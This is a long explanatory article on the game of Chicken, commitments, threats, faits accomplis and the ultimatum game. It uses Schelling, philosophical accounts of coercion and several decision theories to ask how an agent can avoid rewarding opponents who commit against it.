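# Fait Accompli and Threat in Chicken: Designing an Agent That a Unilateral Commitment Cannot Exploit

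## Chicken, commitment and what it means to be exploited

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. Economists and political scientists use the game to model disputes, such as strikes or nuclear crises, in which backing down is bad for a side but neither side backing down is far worse. Biologists call the same game Hawk–Dove.

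In Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view can no longer swerve. The other driver must then give way or crash, and a sensible driver gives way. The tactic works only because the other driver is sensible, so a reputation for good sense gives everyone else a reason to try it. The design problem is whether an agent (a person, a government or a piece of software) can follow a rule that does not reward others for committing against the agent, and how bad the outcome is when the rule fails. Addressing this problem requires some numbers first, and then a fairly strict definition of "exploited".

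### One payoff table

The drivers, A and B, each choose at the same moment whether to swerve or go straight, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **A goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The payoffs measure how much a driver cares about each outcome, scaled so that the driver ranks gambles by their average payoff. A driver with these payoffs would be indifferent between swerving alone for certain, with a payoff of −1, and a gamble with a 1% chance of a crash and a 99% chance of a payoff of 0.

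A player's best reply is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given the other player's action. If B swerves, A's best reply is to go straight, which gives A 5 rather than 0. If B goes straight, A's best reply is to swerve, which gives A −1 rather than −100. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Only the two cells in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight are Nash equilibria.

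Mutual swerving fails it, even though swerving looks prudent. Lawrence Freedman recalls in the New Statesman (2017) that game theorists predicted both drivers would swerve, since humiliation is better than death. The mathematician Anatol Rapoport taught his students a version of that reasoning, which Simpson (2018) reconstructs in *Game Theory and Peace Research*. Each driver chooses the action whose worst case is least bad. In the table above, the worst case is −1 for swerving and −100 for going straight, so both drivers swerve. But a driver who expects the other to reason this way can go straight and collect 5.

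Nothing in the table determines which of the two equilibria the players will reach. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) asks who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one, and describes the regress that follows: "I must concede because he won't. He won't because he thinks I will." *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports that when two simple learning programs play Chicken, neither modeling the other as a learner, one ends up always holding firm and the other always giving way. Small differences in their starting parameters determine which program holds firm.

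There is a third equilibrium, in which both drivers randomize. A mixed strategy is a plan to choose among actions with set probabilities. Suppose B goes straight with probability *p*. Then A expects

- from going straight: 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p*
- from swerving: 0(1 − *p*) − 1*p* = −*p*

If one of these were larger, A would always take that action. A is willing to randomize only when they are equal, which means 5 − 105*p* = −*p*, or *p* = 5/104, about 4.8%. The game is symmetric, so A goes straight with the same probability. The drivers crash about once in 430 meetings, and each has an expected payoff of −5/104, or roughly −0.05.

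That is a poor result. Both drivers would do slightly better by always swerving, if they could trust each other to do it. They can do much better still by tossing a fair coin in public and agreeing that on heads A swerves and B goes straight, and on tails the reverse. Neither has a reason to break the agreement. The driver assigned to swerve expects the other to go straight, and prefers −1 to −100, while the driver assigned to go straight expects the other to swerve, and prefers 5 to 0. Each gets 5 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 2. With these payoffs no arrangement gives both drivers more, because the two payoffs in a cell never add up to more than 4.

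(This last point depends on the numbers. In the version of Chicken that the learning programs played, the average of winning and losing is below the payoff for both giving way, so there the best equal outcome is for both to give way.)

### Throwing away the wheel

If B watches A remove the steering wheel before the cars meet, the payoffs in the table stay the same, but A now acts first and B chooses second. The textbook chapter *Strategic moves and commitment* describes this as a one-stage game becoming a two-stage game.

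We can solve a game like this by working backwards. Once A's wheel is gone, B gets −1 by swerving and −100 by going straight, so B swerves. A can therefore work out in advance that throwing the wheel away guarantees 5. The ordinary game would bring A only about −0.05 if both players randomized, or 2 if they tossed the coin, so A throws the wheel away in either case.

A has made an unconditional commitment, which binds a player to an action whatever the other side does. Schelling distinguishes this from a threat, which binds a player to a particular response to the other side's choice. Economists call a game with a committed first mover a Stackelberg game. Being able to commit can help even a player who has one action that is better whatever the other side does. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) gives an example in which the first player gains by committing to the seemingly worse action,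 because this changes what the second player wants to do.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes the change more generally. A game can be drawn as a tree with a branch for every move. Before play begins, a player who can commit absolutely may cut branches at their own decision points, in view of the other players. This creates a larger game in which the first move is choosing what to cut, and each possible cut leads to its own smaller game. In Chicken, the only cut that matters is the one that removes "swerve". In longer games, the number of possible cuts grows exponentially, and the players may settle the whole game in the commitment phase, leaving no choices to make during play.

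*Strategic moves and commitment* gives two conditions for the trick to work: the other side must be able to observe the commitment, and the player who made it must be unable to reverse it. The table shows why the first matters. If A throws the wheel away and B does not notice, B goes on randomizing as in the mixed equilibrium. A now goes straight every time and expects 5 − 105 × 5/104, or about −0.05, which is the same payoff A expected before the commitment. The second condition matters because if A has a spare wheel under the seat and B knows it, B can keep going straight and wait for A to use it.

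In the film *Rebel Without a Cause* (1955), teenagers drive stolen cars toward a cliff edge, and the first to jump out is the chicken. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, changed the contest to two cars driving toward each other on a long straight road, and used it to attack the "brinkmanship" of the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles. Simpson credits the strategic model to Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. People usually credit the steering-wheel tactic to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who also worked at RAND. Simpson gives Rapoport's retelling of the advice, which is to tear off the wheel in full view of the opponent and throw it away.

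Rapoport was a critic, and his retelling probably overstates Kahn's enthusiasm for the move. Kahn did hold that a player can gain by acting irrationally, or by being expected to. But he also saw that the second driver might have the same idea at the same moment. A 1965 review of his book *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books quotes him warning that the probability of war from playing Chicken "once too often may be very high".

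Schelling had made the same strategic point five years before that book, with a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. His chapter on bargaining rests on the claim that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. One of his examples has nothing to do with danger. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. He shows the seller the contract. He has told no lie, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. (Schelling notes a weakness. The seller might go to the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released from the bet.)

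To explain what these moves have in common, Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Before an accident, there is a time when either party could still prevent it and a later time when neither can. Often there is a period in between when only one can. The law, as he describes it, places responsibility on the party who had the last clear chance. In strategy, when both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges for the other to have that chance.

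Throwing away the wheel leaves B with the last chance to prevent a crash. A's chance ends when the wheel leaves the window, perhaps half a mile out, while B's lasts until the cars are almost touching. Schelling wrote of such positions that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Here B alone decides the outcome, but the most B can get is −1, by swerving.

### What counts as exploitation

B has plainly done badly. A narrow definition of exploitation looks at what the commitment did for A. A broader one, which counts every case where somebody commits and the agent ends up worse off, would make the design problem impossible, because no rule B follows can stop a sufficiently determined driver from causing a crash.

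A exploits B when, given how B responds to commitments, A's expected payoff is higher and B's is lower if A commits than if A does not.

Both comparisons need a baseline, which is what would have happened if A had kept the wheel. The table below assumes that B always swerves when A commits, so committing always gives 5 to A and −1 to B.

| If A does not commit | A gets | B gets | A's gain from committing | B's loss |
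|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both randomize as in the mixed equilibrium | −0.05 | −0.05 | 5.05 | 0.95 |
| Both swerve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| A fair coin decides who swerves | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A goes straight and B swerves anyway | 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A exploits B in the first three rows but not in the last, although B gets the same −1 as before. In the last row, B was going to give way anyway, so throwing away the wheel changed nothing. In ordinary speech, one could fairly say that A takes advantage of such a B, but the commitment is not the cause, so a rule for responding to commitments would not help.

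Suppose instead that B goes straight whenever an opponent has thrown away the wheel, with the coin as the baseline. If A commits anyway, they crash. B is badly harmed, getting −100 where the coin would have given 2. But A has also lost 102 relative to the coin, so A has not exploited B. A either misjudged how B would respond or was going to throw the wheel away whatever B did. An opponent can therefore harm an agent without exploiting it. An agent that never rewards a commitment may still crash, and whether this B does better overall than the B who always swerves depends on how many opponents consider B's response before committing. B could also follow a rule between these extremes and give way some of the time, but how often it can safely do so is a separate calculation.

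The words "at B's expense" matter too, because some commitments do no harm. Two friends lose each other in a city. Each would prefer to meet near their own home, but both would much rather meet than not. One sends the message "I'm walking to the station and my phone is about to die." This is an unconditional commitment, and it may well get the sender the more convenient meeting place. It also leaves the other friend better off if they would otherwise have spent the evening wandering about. An agent that refused on principle to go along with any commitment would miss the meeting.

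### The ultimatum game

Chicken gives each side only two actions, so a second game is useful for modeling a demand that is a little too high. Schelling approaches this second game by imagining a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Once two bargainers there know each other's limits, all that matters is who makes a firm offer first. The other bargainer accepts it because the only alternative is no deal.

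The ultimatum game consists entirely of that situation. Two players have a sum to divide, say $10. The proposer offers a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each player gets the share the proposer named. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. The game then ends, with no chance for a counteroffer.

A responder who cares only about money and always makes the best reply accepts any offer above zero. A proposer who expects this, and who has to offer whole dollars, offers $1 and keeps $9. The responder is then in B's position in Chicken after the wheel has gone, except that here the rules commit the proposer, who cannot choose to stay uncommitted. The test for exploitation therefore compares a low offer with a more even one. With this responder, offering $1 instead of an even split gets the proposer $4 more and the responder $4 less. If the responder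 would turn down $1, the same offer gets the proposer nothing, and refusing it costs the responder a dollar.

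## Telling a fait accompli from a threat

To follow the common advice never to give in to threats, an agent has to recognize a threat. Ordinary usage does not help much, because people apply the word to a blackmailer's letter, a driver with no steering wheel and a bank's reminder about a late payment. The usual starting point is Schelling's definitions, which are narrower.

### Fixing an action and fixing a reaction

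A's commitment in Chicken gives A the first move, whereas a threat commits the threatener to a response to the other side's move. Schelling adds that the response must be one the threatener would rather not carry out when the time comes. Because the threatener plans to move second, a threat is useless unless the other side moves first or the threatener can make it do so. The threatener can try to force this order by demanding a promise in advance, but that does not always work. In Schelling's example, a robber holds up a rich man who happens to carry no cash, and he gets nothing unless he can take a hostage while he waits for payment.

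Schelling illustrates the threat with a small game between two players, Row and Column, in which Column moves first. Each cell lists Row's payoff first, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters to the argument.

| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks i** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row picks ii** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without threats, Column picks I. Row then chooses between 1 and 0, so Row plays i and Column gets 2. Moving first would not help Row, because if Row commits to i, Column still picks I, and if Row commits to ii, Row gets 0. But Row can announce "ii if you pick I, i if you pick II". If Column believes this, Column is choosing between 0 and 1, so it picks II and Row gets 2. If Column picked I anyway, Row would prefer to relent and play i. Both players know that, so the threat works only if Row has given up the option of relenting.

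Schelling describes both commitments and threats as moves in which a player visibly and irreversibly reduces some of their own payoffs. A's commitment in Chicken lowers the payoffs in a whole row of the table, the one for swerving. Any penalty above 99 for swerving would make going straight A's better action whatever B did, and throwing away the steering wheel amounts to an unlimited penalty. Row's threat lowers the payoff in only one cell, where Row plays i after I. That payoff has to fall by more than 1 to make carrying out the threat Row's better action, while the payoff for playing i after II stays the same.

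Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa held that a plausible threat has to hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling disagrees, and Slantchev (2014) also sets out to disprove this in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. Column compares only its own payoffs, which are 1 for giving way and 0 for refusing. Row's loss from carrying out the threat could be a thousand times larger than Column's, and Column would still give way if Row really could not relent.

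In a footnote, Schelling adds that the two players in a two-by-two game cannot both have a use for threats. A threat is worth making only if it gets a player more than simply moving first or second would. Suppose a threat would do this for Row, leaving aside cases in which a threat needs a promise attached.

- Row's best reply to both I and II must be i. If ii were the best reply to I, Row would play it anyway and would have nothing to threaten.
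- Column must prefer I when Row plays i. Otherwise a plain commitment to i would bring Column to II.
- Column must prefer giving way, at (i, II), to the punishment at (ii, I). Otherwise the threat would fail.

For Column to have a use for a threat too, it would need one action that is its best reply whatever Row does, and by the second point that action has to be I. The threat would then have to move Row from i to ii while Column plays I. But Row uses the resulting cell, (ii, I), to punish Column, so Column has no reason to want it.

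Column's best defense is to commit unconditionally to I before Row has threatened anything. Row's threat could then no longer change Column's choice, so Row would do best to take the 1. An agent that protects itself against threats by committing early therefore makes the same kind of move as the driver who throws away the wheel. In Chicken neither driver needs a threat, because whoever commits first gets the best payoff in the table.

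Schelling distinguishes a threat from a "warning", which states what the speaker would do anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is usually a threat. A true warning helps both sides because it heads off an outcome that neither wants. Schelling notes, however, that a threatener may bind himself first and tell the target afterwards. By then he is truthfully reporting his incentives, so the announcement is in effect a warning. The target therefore learns little by asking whether the speaker would really do it, and it is more useful to ask how he came to be in that position.

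### Grabbing the wallet and blocking the track

Schelling gives no technical definition of a fait accompli. In *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, Jackson (2016) recalls going back to the classic works on coercion as a Pentagon strategist and finding little more than casual references to the idea. The term covers two moves that leave the other side in different positions.

The political scientist Dan Altman uses the example of a gunman who wants a wallet. The gunman can shoot the owner and take it, which leaves the owner no choice. He can threaten to shoot unless the owner hands it over. Or he can grab the wallet and leave the owner to decide whether to chase an armed man. The grab is a fait accompli in the sense of taking the prize itself. Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956 was a move of this kind, and Jackson classes it as neither gradual nor coercive. Other states take a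 little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a war, which Schelling calls "salami tactics". Jackson notes Altman's finding that states seeking territory succeeded more often by grabbing it than by coercion.

The other kind of fait accompli binds the player who makes it, without taking anything, and leaves the last choice to the other side, as throwing away the wheel does. Schelling gives the example of striking railway workers in Japan who sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and stopped 192 trains. He suggests that the engineer could reply by setting the throttle to a slow forward speed, climbing down in full view, walking through the station and getting back on when the engine catches up with him. Once he has climbed down, only the strikers can prevent a disaster. They can forestall the engineer's move by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, provided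 that they let him know before he leaves the cab.

The sit-down strike works only if the railway gives way, whereas the gunman who grabbed the wallet has already succeeded. The engineer can therefore refuse by driving on, but the wallet's owner has to start a fight to refuse. If the owner would rather frighten the gunman into returning the wallet, he is the one who has to make a threat. Jackson quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who called the fait accompli "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate".

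### Three questions

An agent that sees a move against it can ask three questions, in this order.

1. Does the harm depend on what the agent does now?
2. Would carrying out the harm cost the other side something, compared with letting the matter drop?
3. Would the other side have made the move if it had known that the agent would not give way?

The first question separates harm that has already happened from harm that the agent can still avoid. The second separates warnings from threats and commitments. The third identifies a responsive opponent, one whose decision to commit depends on how it expects the agent to react. The following test cases, including the grabbed wallet, show how the questions apply.

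| Move | Depends on the agent's choice? | Costly to the other side? | Made even if refusal was certain? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gunman grabs the wallet | No, it has gone | Already done | Yes, unless he was counting on the owner to let him go | Fait accompli (prize taken) |
| A boulder falls toward the car | Yes | There is no other side | Yes | Hazard |
| A driver throws away the wheel | Yes | Yes, a crash | Usually not | Fait accompli (commitment) |
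| A lender will repossess if the borrower stops paying | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Warning |
| A company sends a clerk who cannot negotiate | Yes | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Unclear |
| A responder vows to refuse less than half | Yes | Yes, the share on offer | No | Threat |

The boulder example shows how a careless rule would get the agent killed. An agent that never gives way to anything that leaves it the last chance to avoid a collision will drive into falling rocks. The agent should swerve, because nothing it does affects how many rocks fall and swerving doesn't reward anyone.

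A driver without a steering wheel looks much like a boulder, because both are approaching and neither can stop. If the agent swerves for everything that cannot stop, it gives other people a reason to make themselves unable to stop, or to push boulders at it. The present facts may be the same whether or not someone created the danger to make the agent swerve, so only the history can distinguish the two cases. Likewise, if a rock has a demand for nine dollars painted on it, the agent should ask about whoever painted it. An agent that mistakes a pushed boulder for a natural one rewards the person who pushed it. The opposite mistake is worse in one respect, because the agent doesn't swerve and is crushed without deterring anyone.

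The agent should ask about the last point at which somebody made a choice with other people's reactions in mind. A driver may throw away steering wheels out of habit and pay no attention to who is coming. On the day, the answer to the third question is that he would have done it anyway. But he may have cultivated the habit years ago because people tend to give way to drivers who have it. Schelling points out that it can be rational to destroy one's own rationality, or to pick irrational partners, for this reason. If the driver was simply born reckless, he is closer to a boulder. Many cases will fall in between, and the agent will often have to work with a probability.

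The lender is a simpler case, at least at first. Taking the house usually leaves the lender better off than letting the borrower live there for free. The lender would do it even to a borrower who was certain never to pay, and to that borrower most of all. Calling the letter a threat and ignoring it on principle would be a good way to lose a house. (The question has to be about the repossession. A lender who had known that the borrower would never pay would not have made the loan.)

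But suppose the house is worth less than the legal fees. The lender may still repossess it, because thousands of other borrowers are watching. Schelling lists staking one's reputation among the ways to make a threat believable, so by his definitions the lender's warning is now closer to a threat. The repossession benefits the lender only through its effect on how other people respond, though this does not make the lender's demand unfair.

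Schelling describes principals who send an agent with instructions that the agent visibly cannot change. Arguing with a clerk in this position is like arguing with a boulder, because nothing the customer says will change what the clerk does, even though the clerk may sympathize. The customer should instead ask why the company took away the clerk's discretion. If it did so because customers then give up, it has made a commitment through the clerk. But it may have had other reasons. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock system, which are meant to make the driver not worth threatening. Removing discretion can therefore be a defense or an attack, and the customer can't tell which by looking at the clerk.

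A gunman who says "your wallet or your life" is usually making a threat. The police look harder for a murderer than for a robber, so shooting would raise his risk of being caught. But a robber who would be safer with the witness dead would shoot anyway, so his statement that he will shoot is only a warning. He needs the owner to believe his promise not to shoot after he has the wallet. That promise is harder to make believable, and an owner who doubts it has less reason to hand anything over.

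The responder who vows to refuse less than half is making a threat by every test in the list. Refusing an offer of $4 costs the responder $4, and the vow's only purpose is to change what the proposer offers. This is a problem for anyone who wants the agent simply to ignore threats, because the vow is also the most natural protection against a proposer who offers $1. "I will ignore all threats" has the same structure, since it commits the speaker to accept avoidable harm in order to change what other people do.

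### Should the type of move change the response?

There is a reasonable argument that an agent should treat a fait accompli differently from a threat. When an agent refuses a threat, the threatener has already lost what the threat was meant to gain, and still has to carry it out, which would leave it worse off. Schelling describes a stage after a threat has failed and before anyone has carried it out, in which both sides want to undo the commitment. There is no such stage when one driver has no steering wheel and the other refuses to swerve, because the crash follows from what both have already done.

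In a single encounter, the agent has some reason to treat a threat differently from a fait accompli. Suppose the agent loses 1 if it gives way, 100 if it refuses and the harm occurs, and nothing if it refuses and the other side backs down. Refusing is better only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 100. That chance is 1 if the other driver really has no wheel, but it may be quite low for a threat, since the threatener would prefer not to follow through. If the harm were only 3, the agent should refuse any threat with less than a one in three chance of being carried out.

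But this is a difference in how likely the harm is, and the type of move is a rough guide to that. Some threats leave no second decision. Schelling quotes an old account of the Bhats and Chárans of western India, bards who guarded treasure and guaranteed agreements by threatening to wound or kill themselves if anyone robbed them or broke the agreement. According to the account, they never hesitated to follow through, and that record made the threat work. Some commitments also leave a second decision, as when a driver has a spare steering wheel under the seat.

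The larger problem is that people can turn one type of move into another. Many doubted the American policy of massive retaliation because carrying out the threat would have meant starting a nuclear war over a limited attack. In 1957 Dulles looked forward to a time when the countries around the Soviet Union and China could defend themselves against a conventional attack. An aggressor would then have to choose between failing and starting the nuclear war itself. Schelling reads this as an attempt to pass an awkward decision to the other side. He finds the same idea in a comic strip about an American pilot who has neither the wish nor the authority to attack the ships closing in on a friendly vessel. The pilot has his planes drop burning gasoline in a ring around them, leaving the ships to turn back or sail into the fire.

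So if an agent stood firm against threats but accepted faits accomplis, its opponents would stop making threats and start throwing away their steering wheels. The reverse policy would bring the threats back. If an opponent was counting on the agent to give way, giving way rewards the opponent whichever move it made. The answer to the third question should therefore decide whether refusing has any point, and the type of move should mostly affect the estimate of how much harm refusing will do this time.

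The type does matter a good deal for what the agent can do beforehand. Threats and commitments both depend on communication, so the agent can sometimes defeat them by being hard to reach. As Schelling remarks, a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. But the agent has to be unreachable before the other side commits itself, since missing the message afterwards only ensures the harm. Being hard to reach does not stop a grab and may well make it easier. The agent can defend against a grab by making the prize harder to take, but this can backfire, because an attacker who expects stronger defenses may grab first. Jackson reports that the political scientist Ahmer Tarar traces military grabs to this expectation.

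### Worse off than what?

A more basic objection is that nobody can identify a threat without first assuming how things ought to go. Philosophers have argued about this since Robert Nozick published "Coercion" in 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account (*Coercion*), one person coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence that makes an action less attractive, in order to prevent it, and the other person refrains at least partly for that reason. A gunman who just shoots the owner or grabs the wallet isn't coercing anybody, because he doesn't work through the owner's choice.

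The form of an announcement doesn't show whether it is a threat. "I will do this if and only if you do that" describes a threat and an ordinary sale equally well. The encyclopedia's example is "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a drug company. A threat proposes to make someone worse off than some baseline, and an offer does not. Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events, and his best-known example shows why that is ambiguous. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen.

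Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two diverge, which makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. Michael Gorr asked why preferences should count only when the baselines diverge, and proposed that they should always decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's proposal the power company would coerce every customer it bills. Alan Wertheimer instead used an explicitly moral standard. On his view, a proposal coerces if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice except to comply.

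Moral definitions have a drawback too. In *Coercion*, Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer has every right to say this, but many people would still call it coercion. Purely statistical baselines fail in a different way. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) presents Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative is a "subtraction baseline", which is what would happen without the proposer's own contribution.

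Some philosophers try to do without baselines. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* attributes the need for a baseline to defining coercion by what changes for the victim. Kiener describes an account by Scott Anderson that looks at the coercer instead and is based on large differences in power. The debate remains unsettled. A summary of a 2026 journal article, *Are Markets Coercive?*, rejects both the libertarian view that voluntary exchange cannot be coercive by definition and the view that enforcing property rights is itself coercion. It points out that the second view implies that a person who keeps both kidneys coerces a dying patient who needs one.

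An agent in Chicken can avoid some of this. Philosophers mostly want to know when coercion excuses a wrong or makes consent invalid, and as Kiener notes, some of them doubt that a single concept can serve even those purposes. An agent that is trying not to reward commitments needs to know something narrower, namely what the other side would have done if it had expected a refusal. This is a question of fact that does not depend on anyone's rights, though it is often hard to answer.

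By this test, the slave has no strategic reason to refuse the task, because the owner by stipulation beats him whatever he does, and refusing would not prevent any beatings. This answer is uncomfortable but seems correct as far as it goes, and it does not make the owner's actions any less wrong. Suppose instead that the owner began the daily beatings a month ago so that he could later offer to stop them. The proposal is still an offer when compared with last week. But if the slave applies the test to the whole month and not just to the proposal, he does have a strategic reason to refuse, because the owner would not have started the beatings if he had known that the slave would never trade labor for relief.

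A factual test cannot distinguish the proposer who insists on keeping $9 from the responder who vows to refuse less than half. Both fail it in the same way, since each is counting on the other to yield. To treat them differently, the agent needs a view about what each side should get, which this reference calls the fair payoff. If an even split is fair, the responder's vow still lets the proposer collect $5 by making a fair offer, but a vow to refuse anything below $9 would not. People who disagree about the fair split will disagree about which of the two is the aggressor, and neither Schelling's definitions nor the three questions can settle that disagreement.

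## Why an agent that always makes the best reply is exploited

An agent can understand why its opponent made a commitment and still give in to it. Suppose B knows that A would have kept the wheel if A had expected B to go straight. B still swerves, because B always makes the best reply to what A has already done.

### Working back from the last move

Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the best expected value, given what the agent knows at the moment of choice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an article on a reference website, traces the standard answers in economics to this rule, though most textbooks do not discuss it. The rule gives an act *a* the value

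V(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o*, if the agent were to do *a*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and U(*o*) is how much the agent values each one. Anything already settled when the agent chooses has the same probability whichever act the agent considers.

Once A has removed its steering wheel, B can only choose between −1 for swerving and −100 for going straight, so B swerves. B may know exactly why A removed the wheel, but B's steering can't change A's past reasons.

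A can foresee this before touching the wheel, so A knows it will gain by throwing the wheel away. Solving a game from its last move to its first, as A does here, is called backward induction.

B would do better with a different policy, meaning a full plan for every situation B might observe. The policy is "go straight if A has thrown away the wheel, and otherwise toss a coin to decide who swerves". If A believes that B will follow it, A expects −100 from throwing away the wheel and an average of 2 from the coin toss, so A keeps the wheel. The two drivers are then in a Nash equilibrium, because A would lose by throwing the wheel away, and B's plan to crash doesn't lower B's payoff when B never has to carry it out.

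Game theorists usually rule this equilibrium out because it is not subgame perfect. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point onward, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans are best replies to each other in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. B's plan is not a best reply in the subgame that starts after A has thrown away the wheel, because swerving there would get B 99 more. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, B plans to swerve in that subgame, and A's best reply to that plan is to throw away the wheel.

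The requirement is reasonable because nobody should believe a threat that the speaker would not carry out. It protects an agent that always makes the best reply, as long as its opponent has not committed. Suppose two enemies share a secret that would ruin both, and one demands money to keep quiet. The other can refuse, since publishing the secret would hurt the blackmailer too. In Arbital's version, the blackmailer sets up a machine that will publish the secret unless 10 bitcoins arrive. Under the standard analysis, the victim now pays.

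Subgame perfection therefore predicts fairly well what happens to agents that choose afresh at every point. It is poor advice for designing an agent, because it rejects the policy that would have protected B on the assumption that B would not stick to it. It may also be a poor prediction for agents that learn by trial and error. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) studied learning with constant small disturbances in the ultimatum game, and found that it readily leads to Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect. They attribute this to responders, who tend to be more erratic than proposers. A responder who wrongly refuses $1 loses only $1, so there is little pressure to stop.

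### Choosing by the news

Under evidential decision theory, the best-known rival to the causal rule, an agent chooses the act that it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. The agent considers everything that the act is evidence for, whether or not the act causes it. In an example from Arbital, a parasite makes infected people fonder of cats. A vet has confirmed that a particular cat is free of the parasite, so petting it is harmless, but wanting to pet it is a sign of already being infected. An agent following the causal rule would pet the cat, while one following the evidential rule might not, because petting it would be evidence that the agent was infected.

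This looks like an odd way to treat cats, but it could help in Chicken if A is a good judge of drivers. Suppose that B drives with closed eyes, and that A predicts B's choice correctly with probability *q*. If A predicts that B will swerve, A throws away the wheel. If A predicts that B will go straight, A swerves. An evidential B then expects

- from going straight: 5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 105*q* − 100
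- from swerving: −1*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = −*q*

Going straight is better for B if 106*q* is more than 100, that is, if A is right more than about 94.3% of the time. Against an opponent that good, B goes straight and usually gets 5.

B loses this protection once it sees the wheel on the road. Going straight is then no longer evidence that A kept the wheel, so B again chooses between −1 and −100. If A knows that B will look, A can throw the wheel away without predicting anything else. An evidential B would therefore pay for a blindfold. Arbital describes a similar case, in which an evidential agent begs not to see inside a box. It treats this as a flaw in the theory, since a rational agent should not pay to avoid free information. To resist after seeing the wheel, B would have to choose a policy beforehand and keep to it, and neither theory does that.

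### Nine dollars for a rock

An agent that accepts $1 as the responder in the ultimatum game can also end up with only $1 as the proposer. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* describes a responder who will predictably refuse anything below $9. The proposer gets nothing from any lower offer and $1 from offering $9, so it offers $9. The opponent therefore doesn't have to move first to gain the advantage, and only needs to be visibly unable to accept less.

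The same thing can happen in an ordinary sale. In the article's example, a car is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, a seller who makes the best reply accepts $300 of the $3,000 that the sale creates.

This kind of stubbornness requires no intelligence. An online essay, *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, shows this with a version of the game in which neither side moves first. (LDT is logical decision theory, a rival to both rules above.) Each player names a whole number of dollars. If the numbers total $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named; otherwise, both get nothing. One player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. A clever opponent sees that naming more than $1 would leave both with nothing, so it names $1 and the rock gets $9. Making the opponent cleverer would not help, since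 it already understands the situation.

The essay goes on to prove that every agent has this kind of trouble somewhere. Take any agent X.

- If X always names $1 against the rock, let X play a copy of itself. The two are in the same position, so X can average at most $5, while the rock would have gotten $9 in its place.
- If X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, X averages less than $1 there. A rock with "$1" painted on it would have gotten $1.

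So an agent is not necessarily badly designed just because a rock outearns it in some match. Two $9 rocks playing each other get nothing. And if the rock is just a rock, the agent is right to take the $1. As Arbital says, nobody should turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

An agent that always makes the best reply treats a natural rock, a rock that somebody painted this morning and a program that its owner rewrote last night to name $9 the same way, because each leaves it a choice between $1 and nothing. Once other people notice this, anyone who would otherwise have split the money evenly can get $4 more by imitating the rock.

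### A population of responsive agents

*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) models how common different ways of bargaining become in a population where successful ones spread. Pairs of agents meet to divide a pie, and if their demands add up to more than the pie, both get nothing. An obstinate agent demands a fixed share whoever the opponent is. A responsive agent (Ellingsen's word is "sophisticated") recognizes the opponent's strategy and makes the best reply, so it takes whatever an obstinate opponent leaves. Two responsive agents split the pie equally.

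A population made up entirely of responsive agents seems to do well, with everyone getting half. But a newcomer who demands 90% gets 0.9 in every meeting, so that way of bargaining spreads. It stops spreading only when the greedy agents meet each other too often. If a fraction *g* of the population is greedy and the rest are responsive, the average payoffs are

- greedy: 0.9(1 − *g*)
- responsive: 0.5(1 − *g*) + 0.1*g*

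The average payoffs of greedy and responsive agents are equal when *g* is 0.8. At that point, 64% of meetings are between two greedy agents, who both get nothing, and every agent averages 0.18 instead of 0.5. So the responsive agents lose most of what they had, and the greedy agents end up no better off than the responsive ones.

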